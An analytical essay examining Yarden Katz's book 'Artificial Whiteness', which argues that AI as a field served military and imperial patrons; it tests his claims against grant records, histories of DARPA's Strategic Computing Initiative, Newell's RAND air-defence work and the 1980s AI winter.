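# Yarden Katz's history of artificial intelligence in the service of empire and the military

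## What does Yarden Katz mean by AI "in the service of empire"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been the name of a research field since the 1950s, when the American mathematician John McCarthy coined the term. Practitioners have mostly told the field's history as a series of inventions, from programs that followed logical rules to programs that learned from data. Yarden Katz (2020), in *Artificial Whiteness*, tells it as the history of a label and of the people who paid for it. He argues that AI was held together by its usefulness to powerful patrons, first the American military and later also the large technology companies, and never by a method or scientific goal. His opening chapter, "In the Service of Empire", covers the 1950s to the 2000s.

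Katz worked in academic AI in the early 2000s. He writes that the field's ambitions puzzled and dismayed him from the start, though he needed years to say why. According to the author's note at the bookseller Fishpond, he received a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT in 2014 and was a fellow in systems biology at Harvard Medical School when the book came out. He is now at the University of Michigan, whose page on him lists a 2026 book about a Jewish radical tradition opposed to capitalist science and medicine, and a 2025 article written with Justin Podur, "The Genocide in Palestine Is Powered by Zionism, Not 'AI'". Katz has long put "AI" in quotation marks. In DigiLabour's *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, an interview about the book, he explains that he refuses to treat AI as a "ready-made concept", a coherent force that somebody has to analyse or manage.

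The book has three parts. The first, "Formation", covers the history in one chapter on empire and one on capital, the second of which deals with the 2010s. The second part discusses how AI researchers have portrayed human beings, the experts who criticise AI's effects on prisons and policing, and whiteness. The third looks at dissenters in and around the field and ends with a case for refusing AI altogether. Katz describes the historical part as "an illustrative tour, not a systematic review" and says it is not a detailed intellectual history of the field. Because he chose the examples himself, finding a patron behind each one may reflect his selection.

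### One label, many methods

The usual history of AI is organized by technique. In the "symbolic" age, researchers wrote human knowledge down as symbols and rules. The leading examples were the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that stored specialists' know-how in that form. Neural networks, which learn statistical relationships between inputs and outputs from data, took over in the late 1980s. In this account, the present boom is a revival of neural networks with faster computers and more data.

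Katz thinks these labels help a reader understand what practitioners said about their own work, but he finds them poor as history. They put a system's technical features above everything else about it. They also make each period look more uniform than it was, since symbolic and statistical systems existed side by side and some early programs combined the two. Finally, they do not explain why such different things shared one name, which is the question Katz himself is asking.

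Katz calls the looseness of the name "artificial intelligence" nebulosity, and he documents it well. McCarthy never explicitly defined the term. Edward Feigenbaum and his coeditors left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, an influential 1963 collection of AI papers, because they thought them too speculative; 25 years later, neural networks were the centre of the field. Feigenbaum's program DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements, later counted as the first expert system, yet he remembered colleagues who saw very little artificial intelligence in it. A survey of practitioners in the early 1980s produced 143 definitions of AI. In 1980 Allen Newell, president of the field's new American association, told its members that AI "is to be what we make of it".

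In Katz's account, the methods changed, but the patrons, the stories researchers told to justify the work, and the political aims behind both stayed constant. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA paid for the founders' laboratories, Feigenbaum later held up Japan as a threat to American dominance, and in the 2010s companies and universities put the AI label on projects they had been calling "big data". One recurring story is that of the "magical chip", in which the newest hardware will at last deliver the promised breakthrough. Katz finds it in the rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and with China in the 2010s.

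Katz uses "empire" broadly, to include weapons and surveillance, American economic dominance, and the search for minerals, for which the research institute SRI built an early program called Prospector.

### A "technology of whiteness"

Katz draws two claims about race from this history. He uses "whiteness" to mean an ideology for deciding who may own, vote, work and rule, and he stresses that skin colour alone has never determined who belongs. He follows the legal scholar Cheryl Harris in using "white supremacy" to mean a system in which "whites overwhelmingly control power and material resources".

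Katz first claims that AI serves white supremacy. He says that people have used it to advance projects such as mass incarceration, surveillance and the taking of land, and that its advocates have described it in racial and colonial terms. One of his examples is the physicist Max Tegmark, who observed that ancient Athenians owed their leisure to slaves and asked why robots should not take the slaves' place. The example shows how easily an advocate can use slavery to illustrate abundance, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself, since a writer can choose an ugly metaphor for any labour-saving machine.

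Katz's second claim, which gives the book its title, is that AI serves white supremacy by resembling whiteness in form. He calls the two "isomorphic" because both are hollow and keep changing, guided by the interests of empire and capital.

This makes sense only with Katz's account of how whiteness changes, which he draws from Cedric Robinson, a historian of racism and Black radical thought. Robinson argued that societies built on white supremacy are unstable and survive through a "makeshift patchwork" of science, law and other learning, which their defenders keep mending as conditions change and people resist. Katz's examples come mostly from American law. In the late seventeenth century, Virginia ruled that enslaved Africans who became Christians would remain enslaved, and that the children of enslaved women would be slaves too. English law tended towards the opposite on both points, but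 the new rules kept slaveholders supplied with labour. Much later, the authorities refused citizenship to Japanese applicants because they were not "Caucasian", and to Indian applicants because they were not "white", although anthropologists classed Indians as Caucasian. Katz also gives the example of his grandfather, who came from Oran in Algeria and called himself French, but whom the Jews he joined in Palestine in 1949 hardly saw as white.

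On this view, AI is part of the patchwork, along with older sciences of race such as eugenics. None of them had to be accurate or consistent to be politically useful.

Katz borrows a way of reading from the novelist and critic Toni Morrison, who asked how works in the American literary canon are passed off as universal, and where the pretence fails. He asks the same questions of computer programs. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon set out a theory of thinking that they had built into a program called the General Problem Solver. A diagram in the book sorts human variation into boxes. One box lists "U.S." above "French" and "Chinese", and another lists "Student" above "Worker" and "Hippie". Katz sees a ranking in this, but the order of a list is weak evidence, since something has to come first. His stronger point, taken from the scholar Alison Adam,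 is that Newell and Simon had tested their supposedly general theory on a few young, technically educated men at an American university.

Katz calls such pretences "epistemic forgeries", meaning fictions about knowledge and thought that lend AI its authority. He names three:

- AI systems embody a universal intelligence, a "view from nowhere" that owes nothing to anyone's social position.
- AI systems have matched or overtaken human thought.
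- AI systems reach the truth on their own, while their makers merely set the process going.

Progress in AI since 2020 matters most for the second forgery, which is partly a claim about what machines can do. Katz would probably not change his mind, because he thinks any comparison of machines with people assumes the first forgery, that there is a single universal intelligence by which to rank them.

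Katz's third borrowing is from Edward Said, who criticized Orientalism, the body of Western scholarship about the East. Said read Orientalism as a sign of European and American power, and warned readers not to think of it as a set of lies that would disappear once somebody told the truth. Katz says the same of AI. He argues that it was never an honest but failed attempt to explain thought, so proving that machines cannot think would not end it.

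### Testing the argument

Many labels, such as "national security" and "innovation", are vague and convenient for powerful people. If a shifting meaning and a rich patron were enough to make something a technology of whiteness, the category would be very large. It would include cybernetics, the study of feedback in animals and machines, which by Katz's own account was only loosely organised and also catered to war.

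Some of the vagueness also comes from his method. He counts as AI whatever practitioners, companies and newspapers call AI, so he was unlikely to find a technique common to all of it. A definition by purpose would work better. Katz quotes a retrospective in the field's own *AI Magazine* to show that the founders agreed on neither method nor theory, but according to the same passage, they did share a vision that computers could perform intelligent tasks. He answers that many researchers never wanted human-level intelligence, or thought it impossible. That is true, but human-level intelligence is a more ambitious goal than the one in the passage.

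The comparison with race law also has a weakness. In Virginia, one can see who changed the rule and who profited, but Feigenbaum and his coeditors left neural networks out of their book for an ordinary academic reason: they thought the work was too speculative. For the parallel to hold, Katz needs cases in which someone changed what counted as AI because a patron required it, and his best candidate is the relabelling of the 2010s.

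The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) also treats the label "AI" as political, but without appealing to whiteness. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, she asks how people came to treat AI as a definite thing even while they argue about it. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Verran's phrase "a hardening of the categories", she argues that this settled status makes further investment possible. Katz emphasizes how malleable the concept is, while Suchman emphasizes how settled it has come to seem, but they agree that somebody benefits when it goes unexamined.

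It is harder to say what would count against the thesis. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson remarked that the Pentagon's category of "command and control" was vague enough to include most of AI. Katz uses the remark to show how easily the field fitted military aims, but this kind of fit proves little, since almost any research on computers would have qualified.

His treatment of critics makes the difficulty worse. When Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues found that commercial face-recognition software did badly on black women, Katz objected that their work would help companies build better tools for policing. Activists then campaigned for outright bans, and some experts came to support them. In the interview with DigiLabour, Katz describes this shift too as adaptation under pressure. He says practitioners who resent attacks on their field display AI's "white fragility", after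 Robin DiAngelo's term for white people's defensiveness when someone brings up race. So experts confirm the thesis whether they repair the technology, turn against it or defend it. The thesis does leave some room for counterexamples, because Katz devotes a chapter to people in or around AI who broke with its military agenda, and he takes their dissent seriously. But he says much more about how to recognise service to empire than about how to recognise its absence.

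The best reply in his text starts from Said. Katz wants to explain how a concept's content can keep changing while its direction stays the same, and whiteness is the clearest case he knows. He does not infer whiteness from vagueness alone. He told Roberto Sirvent of the website Black Agenda Report that AI is a flexible conceptual "technology", meaning that the tool is the idea of AI, whatever program happens to carry the name. Whether each program helped the Pentagon then matters less than whether people kept invoking AI, decade after decade, to win money and consent for the same kinds of project.

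That version would be wrong if the justifications changed with every patron, or if the field had flourished for long periods on money and purposes that had nothing to do with state or corporate power. So the reply preserves the historical half of the argument but leaves "isomorphic" as an analogy. A reader could accept everything Katz says about patronage and still think that race law is the wrong model for it.

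### Reception

Reviewers liked the book but mostly did not address these questions. Gregory Laynor, writing in the journal *Information & Culture*, admitted that explaining AI through Morrison and Robinson might seem outlandish, but called the result a much-needed challenge to the label's mystique. He singled out the pages on the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that researches police surveillance and organises against it. *The Manifest Destiny of Computing*, a review essay in Public Books, fully accepts the parallel between AI and whiteness. It also suggests that white-supremacist violence and the racism in current technology may be one phenomenon, which Katz's two claims do not require.

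Joy Lisi Rankin (2020), replying to Katz's announcement on a mailing list for historians of computing, called the book "sorely needed" before she had a copy. She led research on gender, race and power at the AI Now Institute, one of the centres that Katz accuses of giving the prison system a progressive gloss. Later work on AI and colonialism makes a charge close to the first forgery Katz describes. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) argues that the social systems around AI reinforce "Western universalism" by imposing colonial values on the global South. This argument does not depend on Katz's claim about form.

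Substantial criticism of the book is hard to find. The closest is an attack on a different work, Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), which argued that films, stock pictures and robot makers mostly portray intelligent machines as white in colour, ethnicity or both. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) replied that the paper offered only 39 images and that plastic is naturally white. These objections don't apply to Katz, who sets robots aside early in the book and says that most of what people call AI looks more like "a convoluted statistical bureaucracy".

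Two other remarks in the Quillette essay do apply to Katz's argument. The first is that conquest depended on superior weapons and that race was incidental to it. If that is right, a historian could keep the military half of Katz's story and drop the racial half. The second is that AI does have an essence, the automation of mathematics and logic. Katz has an answer to this from the British mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed the field for a government research council in 1973. Lighthill asked what separates AI from everything else people do with computers if it is only automation.

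## Did military money shape the founding of the field?

Katz dates the alliance between AI and the Pentagon almost to the field's birth. By the 1950s, he writes, senior officers hoped that computers would control weapons, carry out surveillance and rehearse strategic decisions. In 1958 Colonel W. H. Tetley imagined military systems becoming one "vast computer system under centralized control". The Pentagon became the main patron of American AI in the 1960s, but it is harder to show that its money shaped the field's ideas. The evidence for that influence is better for the 1970s than for the founding.

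### The name and the Dartmouth meeting

John McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth College when he proposed a summer of work on thinking machines. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled hearing of a successful summer study on some defence topic by RAND, a military think tank, and thinking a similar effort might bring progress on machine intelligence. He also wanted a bolder name than *Automata Studies*, the the title of a volume of papers he had collected with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. That title was modest enough to satisfy Shannon, but McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. This time he decided to "nail the flag to the mast" and chose "artificial intelligence".

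McCarthy also wanted to distance his work from cybernetics, which already offered an account of intelligence and had been founded by the eminent MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. He thought the cyberneticians' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he later wrote that he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. By this account, the name "artificial intelligence" was first meant to distinguish one group of academics from another, and no patron asked for it.

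The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, paid for the meeting. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months. Robert Morison, a director at the Foundation, offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble" on ideas that he and his colleagues found hard to grasp. The Foundation had supported Wiener's work on feedback in the human body in the 1940s, so it was hardly favoring AI over cybernetics.

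The summer of 1956 produced little. Most participants stayed briefly and came at different times, and McCarthy remembered no real joint work and no report. The participants did not settle on a theory either. Ray Solomonoff wanted to convince everyone of machine learning, which was far from McCarthy's logic. The only results from working programs came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, and the team of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose Logic Theory Machine proved theorems.

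RAND employed both Newell and Shaw. It moved Newell to Pittsburgh to work with Simon, according to *Allen Newell*, a memorial tribute from the National Academies Press. So although a charity paid for the meeting, a military think tank had paid for some of the best work brought to it.

### What the grant records count

Large sums arrived after 1962, when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took charge of a new computing office at the Pentagon's ARPA (later DARPA). McCarthy credited Licklider with winning the money by arguing that the military was building huge command and control systems without supporting the basic science behind them.

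Katz used freedom of information law to obtain DARPA's records of the grants it categorised as "artificial intelligence" from 1963 to 2017. Until the early 1970s, essentially all of these went to MIT, where Marvin Minsky had cofounded a laboratory, and to Stanford, where McCarthy ran one. No other university appears in the records before 1972, when Carnegie Mellon received a grant. Between 1970 and 1980, MIT, Stanford and SRI together received more than 70% of the money.

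Carnegie, where Simon and Newell worked, is suspiciously absent from the records. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, writes that ARPA began funding Simon, Newell and other pioneers at unprecedented levels soon after its creation in 1958. That may be a few years too early, but by his account Carnegie had AI money long before 1972. The most likely explanation is that the work went by another name. McCarthy recalled that Newell and Simon went on calling it "complex information processing" for some years, so a clerk looking for "artificial intelligence" would have missed it. The records also leave out the Navy and the Air Force, which ran their own research programmes.

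They are therefore a good guide to when DARPA used the term, but they understate how much the military spent on such research. The additional spending supports Katz's general case for dependence on military money. It weakens his figures on concentration only slightly, because adding Carnegie raises the number of favoured universities from two to three.

### From air-defence crews to a theory of thought

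Katz's most detailed example of military work turning into a model of the mind is Newell's. Newell decided on a scientific career while serving on a Navy ship at the Bikini nuclear tests, where he mapped the radiation, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997). In 1951 he joined RAND's new Systems Research Laboratory. *SDC Documents 1950 1957* lists the lab's early staff as three psychologists and Newell, a mathematician.

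Chapman (1957), one of the psychologists, wrote in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* that analysts predicting how well a military system would perform usually allowed for the people in it with a "degradation factor". Chapman explained that the laboratory was meant to help RAND understand those people better.

Between 1952 and 1954 the laboratory ran a mock air-defence station. Military crews and student volunteers, all men, used simulated radar and other information to direct interceptors and weapons against approaching planes. The experimenters varied the number of attackers and other conditions to see how the crews coped. To motivate the men, they stressed the importance of national defence "with as much dramatic impact as we could muster". *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's abstract, describes how the psychologists struggled to keep their distance because the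 simulation needed their constant intervention.

Newell called the situation facing a crew its "task environment", a phrase he used as the subtitle of his RAND paper *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II* (1955). In it, he discussed how to construct a situation that suited the task and gave the experimenters enough control to collect useful data.

A few years later the phrase turned up in the General Problem Solver, a program Newell and Simon built with Shaw. A task environment was now a set of operators, or permitted moves, and their possible outcomes, all written in symbols. In a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, the operators are the boat trips. The program compares the present state with the goal and looks for an operator that would reduce a difference between them. If it can't use that operator yet, it sets a smaller goal of reaching a state where it can. Newell and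 Simon proposed that people do much the same. "Man", they wrote, is "an information processing system, at least when he is solving problems".

Katz concludes that they took a framework developed around military tasks and presented it as universal intelligence. The link is real, since the same man used the same phrase while working for the same employer, and his 1955 paper shows that the military use came first.

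It explains the theory itself less well. Any psychologist who wants clean results has to arrange the task and control its difficulty, whether the subjects are radar crews or typists. The air-defence studies were also about teams. Chapman and colleagues (1959), in *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, concluded that complex systems perform well when managers harness "the learning ability of men in organizations", and the military built a training programme on their findings. The General Problem Solver was a single reasoner with a fixed list of moves, and it left out most of what the RAND group had learned about crews.

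Simon came from the study of management. In 1958 he told an audience of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military and business decisions, that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity". The theory would probably have been much the same if Newell had spent those years studying an insurance office.

The radar screens may have mattered more than the phrase. Newell had to produce realistic displays that changed from moment to moment, so he and Shaw programmed an IBM card calculator to generate them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen*, this gave the pair early experience of using computers for non-numerical work, which the Logic Theory Machine required. Air defence gave AI a working partnership and a skill, and there is better evidence for that than for the claim that it supplied a concept of mind.

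### Rivals with the same patrons

If military money gave AI its character, other fields that received such money should resemble AI, and fields that didn't should differ from it. The military also funded AI's two nearest rivals.

The Perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, adjusted numerical weights until its outputs matched the ones its trainer wanted, rather than manipulating symbols. The Office of Naval Research paid for the work, and the Navy showed it off to reporters in 1958. Five years later, Feigenbaum and his coeditors kept such research out of *Computers and Thought*. Academics made this division between neural network and symbolic research, and both kinds had military funding.

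Cybernetics grew partly out of Wiener's wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Wiener refused military work after the war, but others in the field did not. Heinz von Foerster, who ran a cybernetics laboratory at the University of Illinois with Navy and Air Force support, remembered officials telling him, "as long as you are not interested in intelligence we can't fund you". When he tried to explain that they had misunderstood the term, they assured him they knew exactly what they were paying for. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer called AI "a con trick" for raising Pentagon money to do what cyberneticians were already doing.

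Both men were recalling a competition they had lost, so they had reason to blame the judges. Their story is still Katz's best evidence that the word itself attracted money, but it does not show that officials preferred one method to another. Tetley's views come closer to showing that. He thought distributed feedback might be too brittle for air defence and favoured centrally controlled programs, such as Shannon's chess player. Central control resembles a military chain of command, so it would understandably appeal to an officer. But Tetley was one colonel at a conference, and the Navy was backing the Perceptron that same year.

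### The doubts of the 1970s

Military patrons could also pay for criticism of AI. In the summer of 1965 RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote a report comparing AI to alchemy. Paul Armer, who worked at RAND, thought the report was "lousy philosophy" and delayed it for about nine months, but RAND eventually published it.

ARPA cut its AI funding soon afterwards, in the early 1970s. Garvey attributes the cuts to broken promises. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered researchers caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" because nobody felt able to promise less in a new proposal than in the last one. Moravec said ARPA decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. Congress had also passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct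 and apparent relationship to a military function.

In Britain, the setback for AI came from a civilian body, the Science Research Council. McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the council's head commissioned James Lighthill's 1973 report to help it decide which funding requests to support. Lighthill doubted that AI was a distinct field, though he judged its automation of narrow, specialised tasks "moderately successful". In a BBC television debate with Lighthill, McCarthy argued that physicists had failed to master turbulence in a hundred years, so AI researchers shouldn't give up after twenty. By McCarthy's account, Lighthill replied that the physicists should give up on turbulence too, but the BBC left the reply out of the broadcast.

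Some British researchers later regained their funding by calling their work "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Katz's argument depends on cases like this, in which a patron clearly changed what people called AI. But this patron was a civilian research council, and it made researchers drop the name "AI".

DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, George Heilmeier, wanted tangible goals and schedules. The agency asked AI researchers for a road map of past achievements and future milestones, and those drafting it found the work painful. In November 1975 Newell complained to his coauthors that "our characterizations of our field do not fill him with scientific ecstasy", and added that nobody could transform a science by rhetoric alone. Heilmeier may have been less of an enemy than they thought, since Katz notes that he later championed AI at Texas Instruments.

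SRI responded to this kind of pressure by presenting DARPA with a table of possible AI tasks in 1975, among them a "tactical commander's management aide" and "missile range picture analysis". Its staff scored each task from 1 to 10, rating separately its importance to the Defense Department, its importance to the rest of society, its technical feasibility and the effort it would take.

Katz concludes too much from the table. He cites it to show that researchers described their work through military tasks "already in the 1960s", and that the branches of AI had a military frame from the start. But his own note dates the report to May 1975, when SRI was trying to satisfy a sceptical funder under a law that demanded military relevance. The topics at Dartmouth, before ARPA existed, included language, neural networks and the extraction of meaning from sensory input, which are recognisably among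 the branches the Pentagon later funded. Researchers had chosen these topics in a proposal to a charity, and they added the military applications afterwards.

### Money with "no constraints"

Minsky remembered the ARPA of the 1960s as "heaven", a philanthropic institute run by his own students "with no constraints and no committees". Patrick Winston, one of those students, said that "individual princes of science" had always run the agency. In *The computer got it wrong*, a history thesis on AI and race in the Cold War, Searson (2022) reports that McCarthy at times described his own defence funding as having no strings attached, but argues that the projects at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory were nonetheless bound up with the military-industrial complex.

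Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who refused military money, gave the most probing answer to such recollections. Writing in 1985 for the magazine of Science for the People, an antiwar group, he argued that the military states its aims so vaguely that they cover almost every branch of AI, and that researchers then shape their projects to fit without being ordered to. He thought a student who wanted to do something else might still find money but would not find a supervisor, because the whole laboratory was already working on the military effort.

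Weizenbaum was describing the Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA's large programme of the 1980s, so his examples cannot settle what happened in Minsky's laboratory twenty years earlier. His mechanism does explain how Minsky could have felt free and still served a military purpose, but it is hard to test, because a researcher who has adapted to a patron will write the same proposals as one who already likes the patron's problems.

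McCarthy had already quarrelled with Weizenbaum in the 1970s over the charge that the Defense Department supported speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls. He called this "biased, baseless, false" and attributed it to political malice. He added that scientists who failed to defend the department against unjust attacks had harmed the country. His reply defended the Pentagon's motives but does not answer Weizenbaum's later point, because researchers can shape their work to suit a patron whose intentions are honourable.

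Historians of the period differ in similar ways, though their accounts are compatible. Paul Edwards, on whom Katz relies, argues in *The Closed World* that Cold War strategy and computing rested on the same picture of the world as a system that calculation could control. He ties AI to the military's wish to integrate people and machines. In *Transforming Computer Technology*, Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill focus more on the people who ran ARPA's computing office. Licklider and his successors came from the research community, backed work they believed in, and justified it to their superiors as useful for command and control. Edwards explains why generals found thinking machines plausible, while Norberg and O'Neill explain who picked the projects, which in the 1960s was mostly people like Minsky. Katz's claim that researchers kept reorganising the field around an imperial agenda fits the years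 after 1970 better.

Nobody has studied the military funding of the 1960s the way Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied recent Pentagon funding in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They collected 7,187 documents from Defense Department calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023, sorted them with search and clustering software, then read a selection closely. Even calls for "basic research", which supposedly has no application in view, repeatedly referred to military uses. A fellowship for "blue sky" work required that it relate to long-term national security needs, and another basic research call concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

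Widder and colleagues describe the relationship between military funders and researchers as "mutual enlistment". Funders steer researchers towards military problems, and researchers supply the terms in which funders think. In its calls for grant proposals, the Pentagon often praises a technique and then names one small problem that stops it working in the field, which becomes the reason for the next round of funding. Widder and colleagues studied these calls, but did not examine which grants the Pentagon awarded or whether researchers changed their work to win one. They present their reading as indicative, not as a survey.

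Their clearest evidence that laboratories influenced the military concerns deep learning, the kind of neural network behind the present boom. In 2017 and 2018 officials wrote of its "crippling fragility", and several calls for proposals barred applicants from using it. Within a few years, after deep learning had come to dominate academic and commercial AI, officials were calling its military use inevitable, though they could point to few public successes in war.

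## How does Katz explain the booms and slumps from 1980 to the 2000s?

DARPA was unenthusiastic about AI in the mid-1970s, but by 1983 it had won approval for a computing programme that would cost more than its computing office had spent in the previous twenty years. Katz attributes this partly to a scare about Japan. He thinks the pattern repeated with each new kind of machine, as promoters tied it to American power and funding followed.

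### The Japanese threat

In the early 1980s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation Project, a plan to renew the economy with expert systems and special hardware to run them. In response, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Their proposals included funding hardware suited to the kind of program Feigenbaum was developing.

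Katz discusses the book's cover, which shows the Statue of Liberty with the made-up face of a geisha, printed in relief, and a robotic arm holding the torch. He reads it as an old racist story in which a foreign enemy takes over a white woman's body and the nation's men must defend her. The image is plainly Orientalist. But Katz treats it as the work of Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who may not have chosen it, since publishers usually commission covers.

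Katz found a letter in Feigenbaum's papers in which McCorduck suggested, while they were pitching the book in 1982, that they offer a "hellish vision" of losing to Japan and a "celestial vision" of meeting the challenge. Feigenbaum then took the warning to Congress, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing". Americans had used "manifest destiny" in the nineteenth century to justify taking the continent, so the phrase readily supports Katz's imperial reading. Some of Feigenbaum's colleagues called him Chicken Little. In 1992 the *New York Times* reported that some computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the threat to get government money.

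DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was just as calculating. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the resulting programme, quote him as later saying, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He claimed to have visited Japan to gather material for the argument. The two historians are unusually well placed to report this. DARPA commissioned their book but later withdrew its support because the head of its computing office feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

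They also give reasons for the programme that had little to do with Japan. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office when it began, believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and could together produce intelligent machines. President Reagan was already expanding military research. The scare over Japan explains how Cooper sold the plan to Congress better than why Kahn wanted it.

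### What the money bought

The Strategic Computing Initiative cost almost exactly $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. In 1983, American firms also formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), to compete with Japan. Within three years, according to a reporter Katz cites, MCC had abandoned its goal of building a revolutionary AI computer.

Katz adds that in 1984 the Defense Department paid for 71% of MIT's computer science department and 62% of its AI laboratories. Both depended heavily on military funding, but this dependence was not specific to AI, since the AI laboratories relied on the military slightly less than the department did. Little of this funding could have come from Strategic Computing, which had only just begun awarding contracts.

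Much of the billion went to things other than AI. *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions new computer designs and gallium arsenide chips, and describes the three applications meant to attract the armed services: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. The AI research programme received about a fifth of the money in 1986 and 1987.

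Roland and Shiman found that people disagreed about what the programme was. Some thought it was an AI programme, others a supercomputer programme, and others "a pot of money". Cooper and Kahn never agreed on this themselves, and the vagueness helped them because each supporter could back the version he preferred. Katz says much the same about the vagueness of AI, but in this case the programme's name and plan were vague.

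### How cold was the AI winter?

Historians usually call the slump that began in the mid-to-late 1980s the "AI winter". Katz agrees that the term "AI" lost favour. In 1988 a newspaper reported that software companies were avoiding it because of its bad press. An entrepreneur who had raised millions for expert systems compared the rush into AI to the Dutch tulip craze, and thought AI a "more virulent case" because it was harder to define. But Katz denies that the work stopped. Some companies moved their AI groups into other divisions, and American Express was still a favourite example of a successful user. He also finds no sign of a winter in DARPA's grant records, where funding fell only later, in the 1990s.

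The budgets in Roland and Shiman partly contradict him. In 1986 Congress and a new deficit law forced cuts across the Defense Department, and Reagan made them worse for DARPA by exempting his missile-defence project. The cuts did not yet single out AI. The AI part of Strategic Computing fell only from a planned $21.5 million to $19.8 million and rose to $22.9 million the next year, while the programme for new computer designs lost more than a third of its money.

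AI funding fell after the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. Schwartz thought AI was possible in theory but nowhere near ready, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon, where beating the galley slaves harder would not help. On one trip, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while researchers stood at the other, one at a time, and justified their funding in fifteen minutes or less. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million by 1989. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had initially pressed for more cuts, later restored much of the money for basic AI research for 1991.

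The Pentagon did have an AI winter, but it was milder than the name suggests, because funding fell by about a third and partly recovered within a few years.

Katz's records could fail to show the slump for several reasons. DARPA's coding of grants may not match what Schwartz's office budgeted as AI and robotics. In the mid-1980s the agency also began giving AI grants to more universities, including Columbia and Maryland, so the total could stay steady while older centres lost money. About half of Strategic Computing's early projects were in industry, where DARPA typically used contracts, which the records leave out if they cover only grants. The records certainly leave out the money that private investors had put into the expert-system companies.

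The same problem affects his claim that the real stagnation came in the 1990s. Programs that reason with probabilities were then replacing programs based on logic, and Katz himself notes that researchers often developed them under the names "data mining" or "information retrieval". Some of the later fall in AI grants may therefore have occurred because AI work was funded under other names.

Katz also overstates the role of the label "AI" in ending the boom. Investors who had been promised a general-purpose expert system, a shell that customers could fill with knowledge of their own subject, had good reason to leave however anyone defined AI. DARPA had paid two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build such a system. The original plan called for systems with 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second, and neither company came close. Teknowledge's program was late and deficient,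 and General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted software in the common programming language C, which the DARPA contract did not cover. IntelliCorp's researchers each solved part of the problem, but the parts did not fit together. Both firms survived by building systems for one customer at a time, while most of their rivals disappeared.

DARPA also changed its own vocabulary. In an unreleased 1989 plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, the agency made "machine intelligence" a branch of "software" rather than a separate category. Here a patron did redefine the category, but Roland and Shiman attribute the change to disappointment that the programs had not scaled up, even with faster computers.

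### Neural networks join the field

Neural networks, once shut out of AI, had become the main example of it by the early 1990s. In 1987 DARPA asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess them, and it began to invest after a favourable report. Katz argues that the old story about American supremacy continued with the new method. He gives the example of the ten-year project with which Japan followed the Fifth Generation in 1992. The project included neural networks and offered grants to foreign universities and agencies. The American government declined to take part, amid worry that Japan would "siphon off advanced American technology".

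The example comes five years after DARPA's study, so it cannot explain why the agency took up neural networks. Schwartz's motives explain it better. He had lost faith in expert systems, wanted new ideas and started a programme in neural modelling even as he cut the rest of AI. Neural networks could be presented as part of a national rivalry once they mattered, but DARPA had already taken them up for technical reasons.

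Katz also points out in his notes that a 1991 DARPA paper on the military use of neural networks never mentions artificial intelligence. The paper presents neural networks as a way of analysing data, to be compared with other statistical methods.

### "If it's good for war, it's AI"

Katz next claims that anything can count as AI if it serves a military purpose. His main example is DART, a planning tool that helped the American military schedule the movement of troops, vehicles, food and ammunition from Europe to Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War of 1990–91. In 1994 the Commerce Department reported that DART had solved a "logistical nightmare". Pentagon sources said this one program had more than repaid thirty years of DARPA's spending on AI.

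The figure is questionable because Katz quotes no calculation behind it, and any saving depends on how well the planners would have managed without DART. Roland and Shiman report a more modest claim, that DART justified only the AI spending of the Strategic Computing years. DARPA badly needed a success by then. It had cancelled its robotic land vehicle, and the pilot's assistant never entered service. Robert Simpson, who managed AI projects at the agency, had already drawn up a list of more than eighty working or prototype systems to defend his budget.

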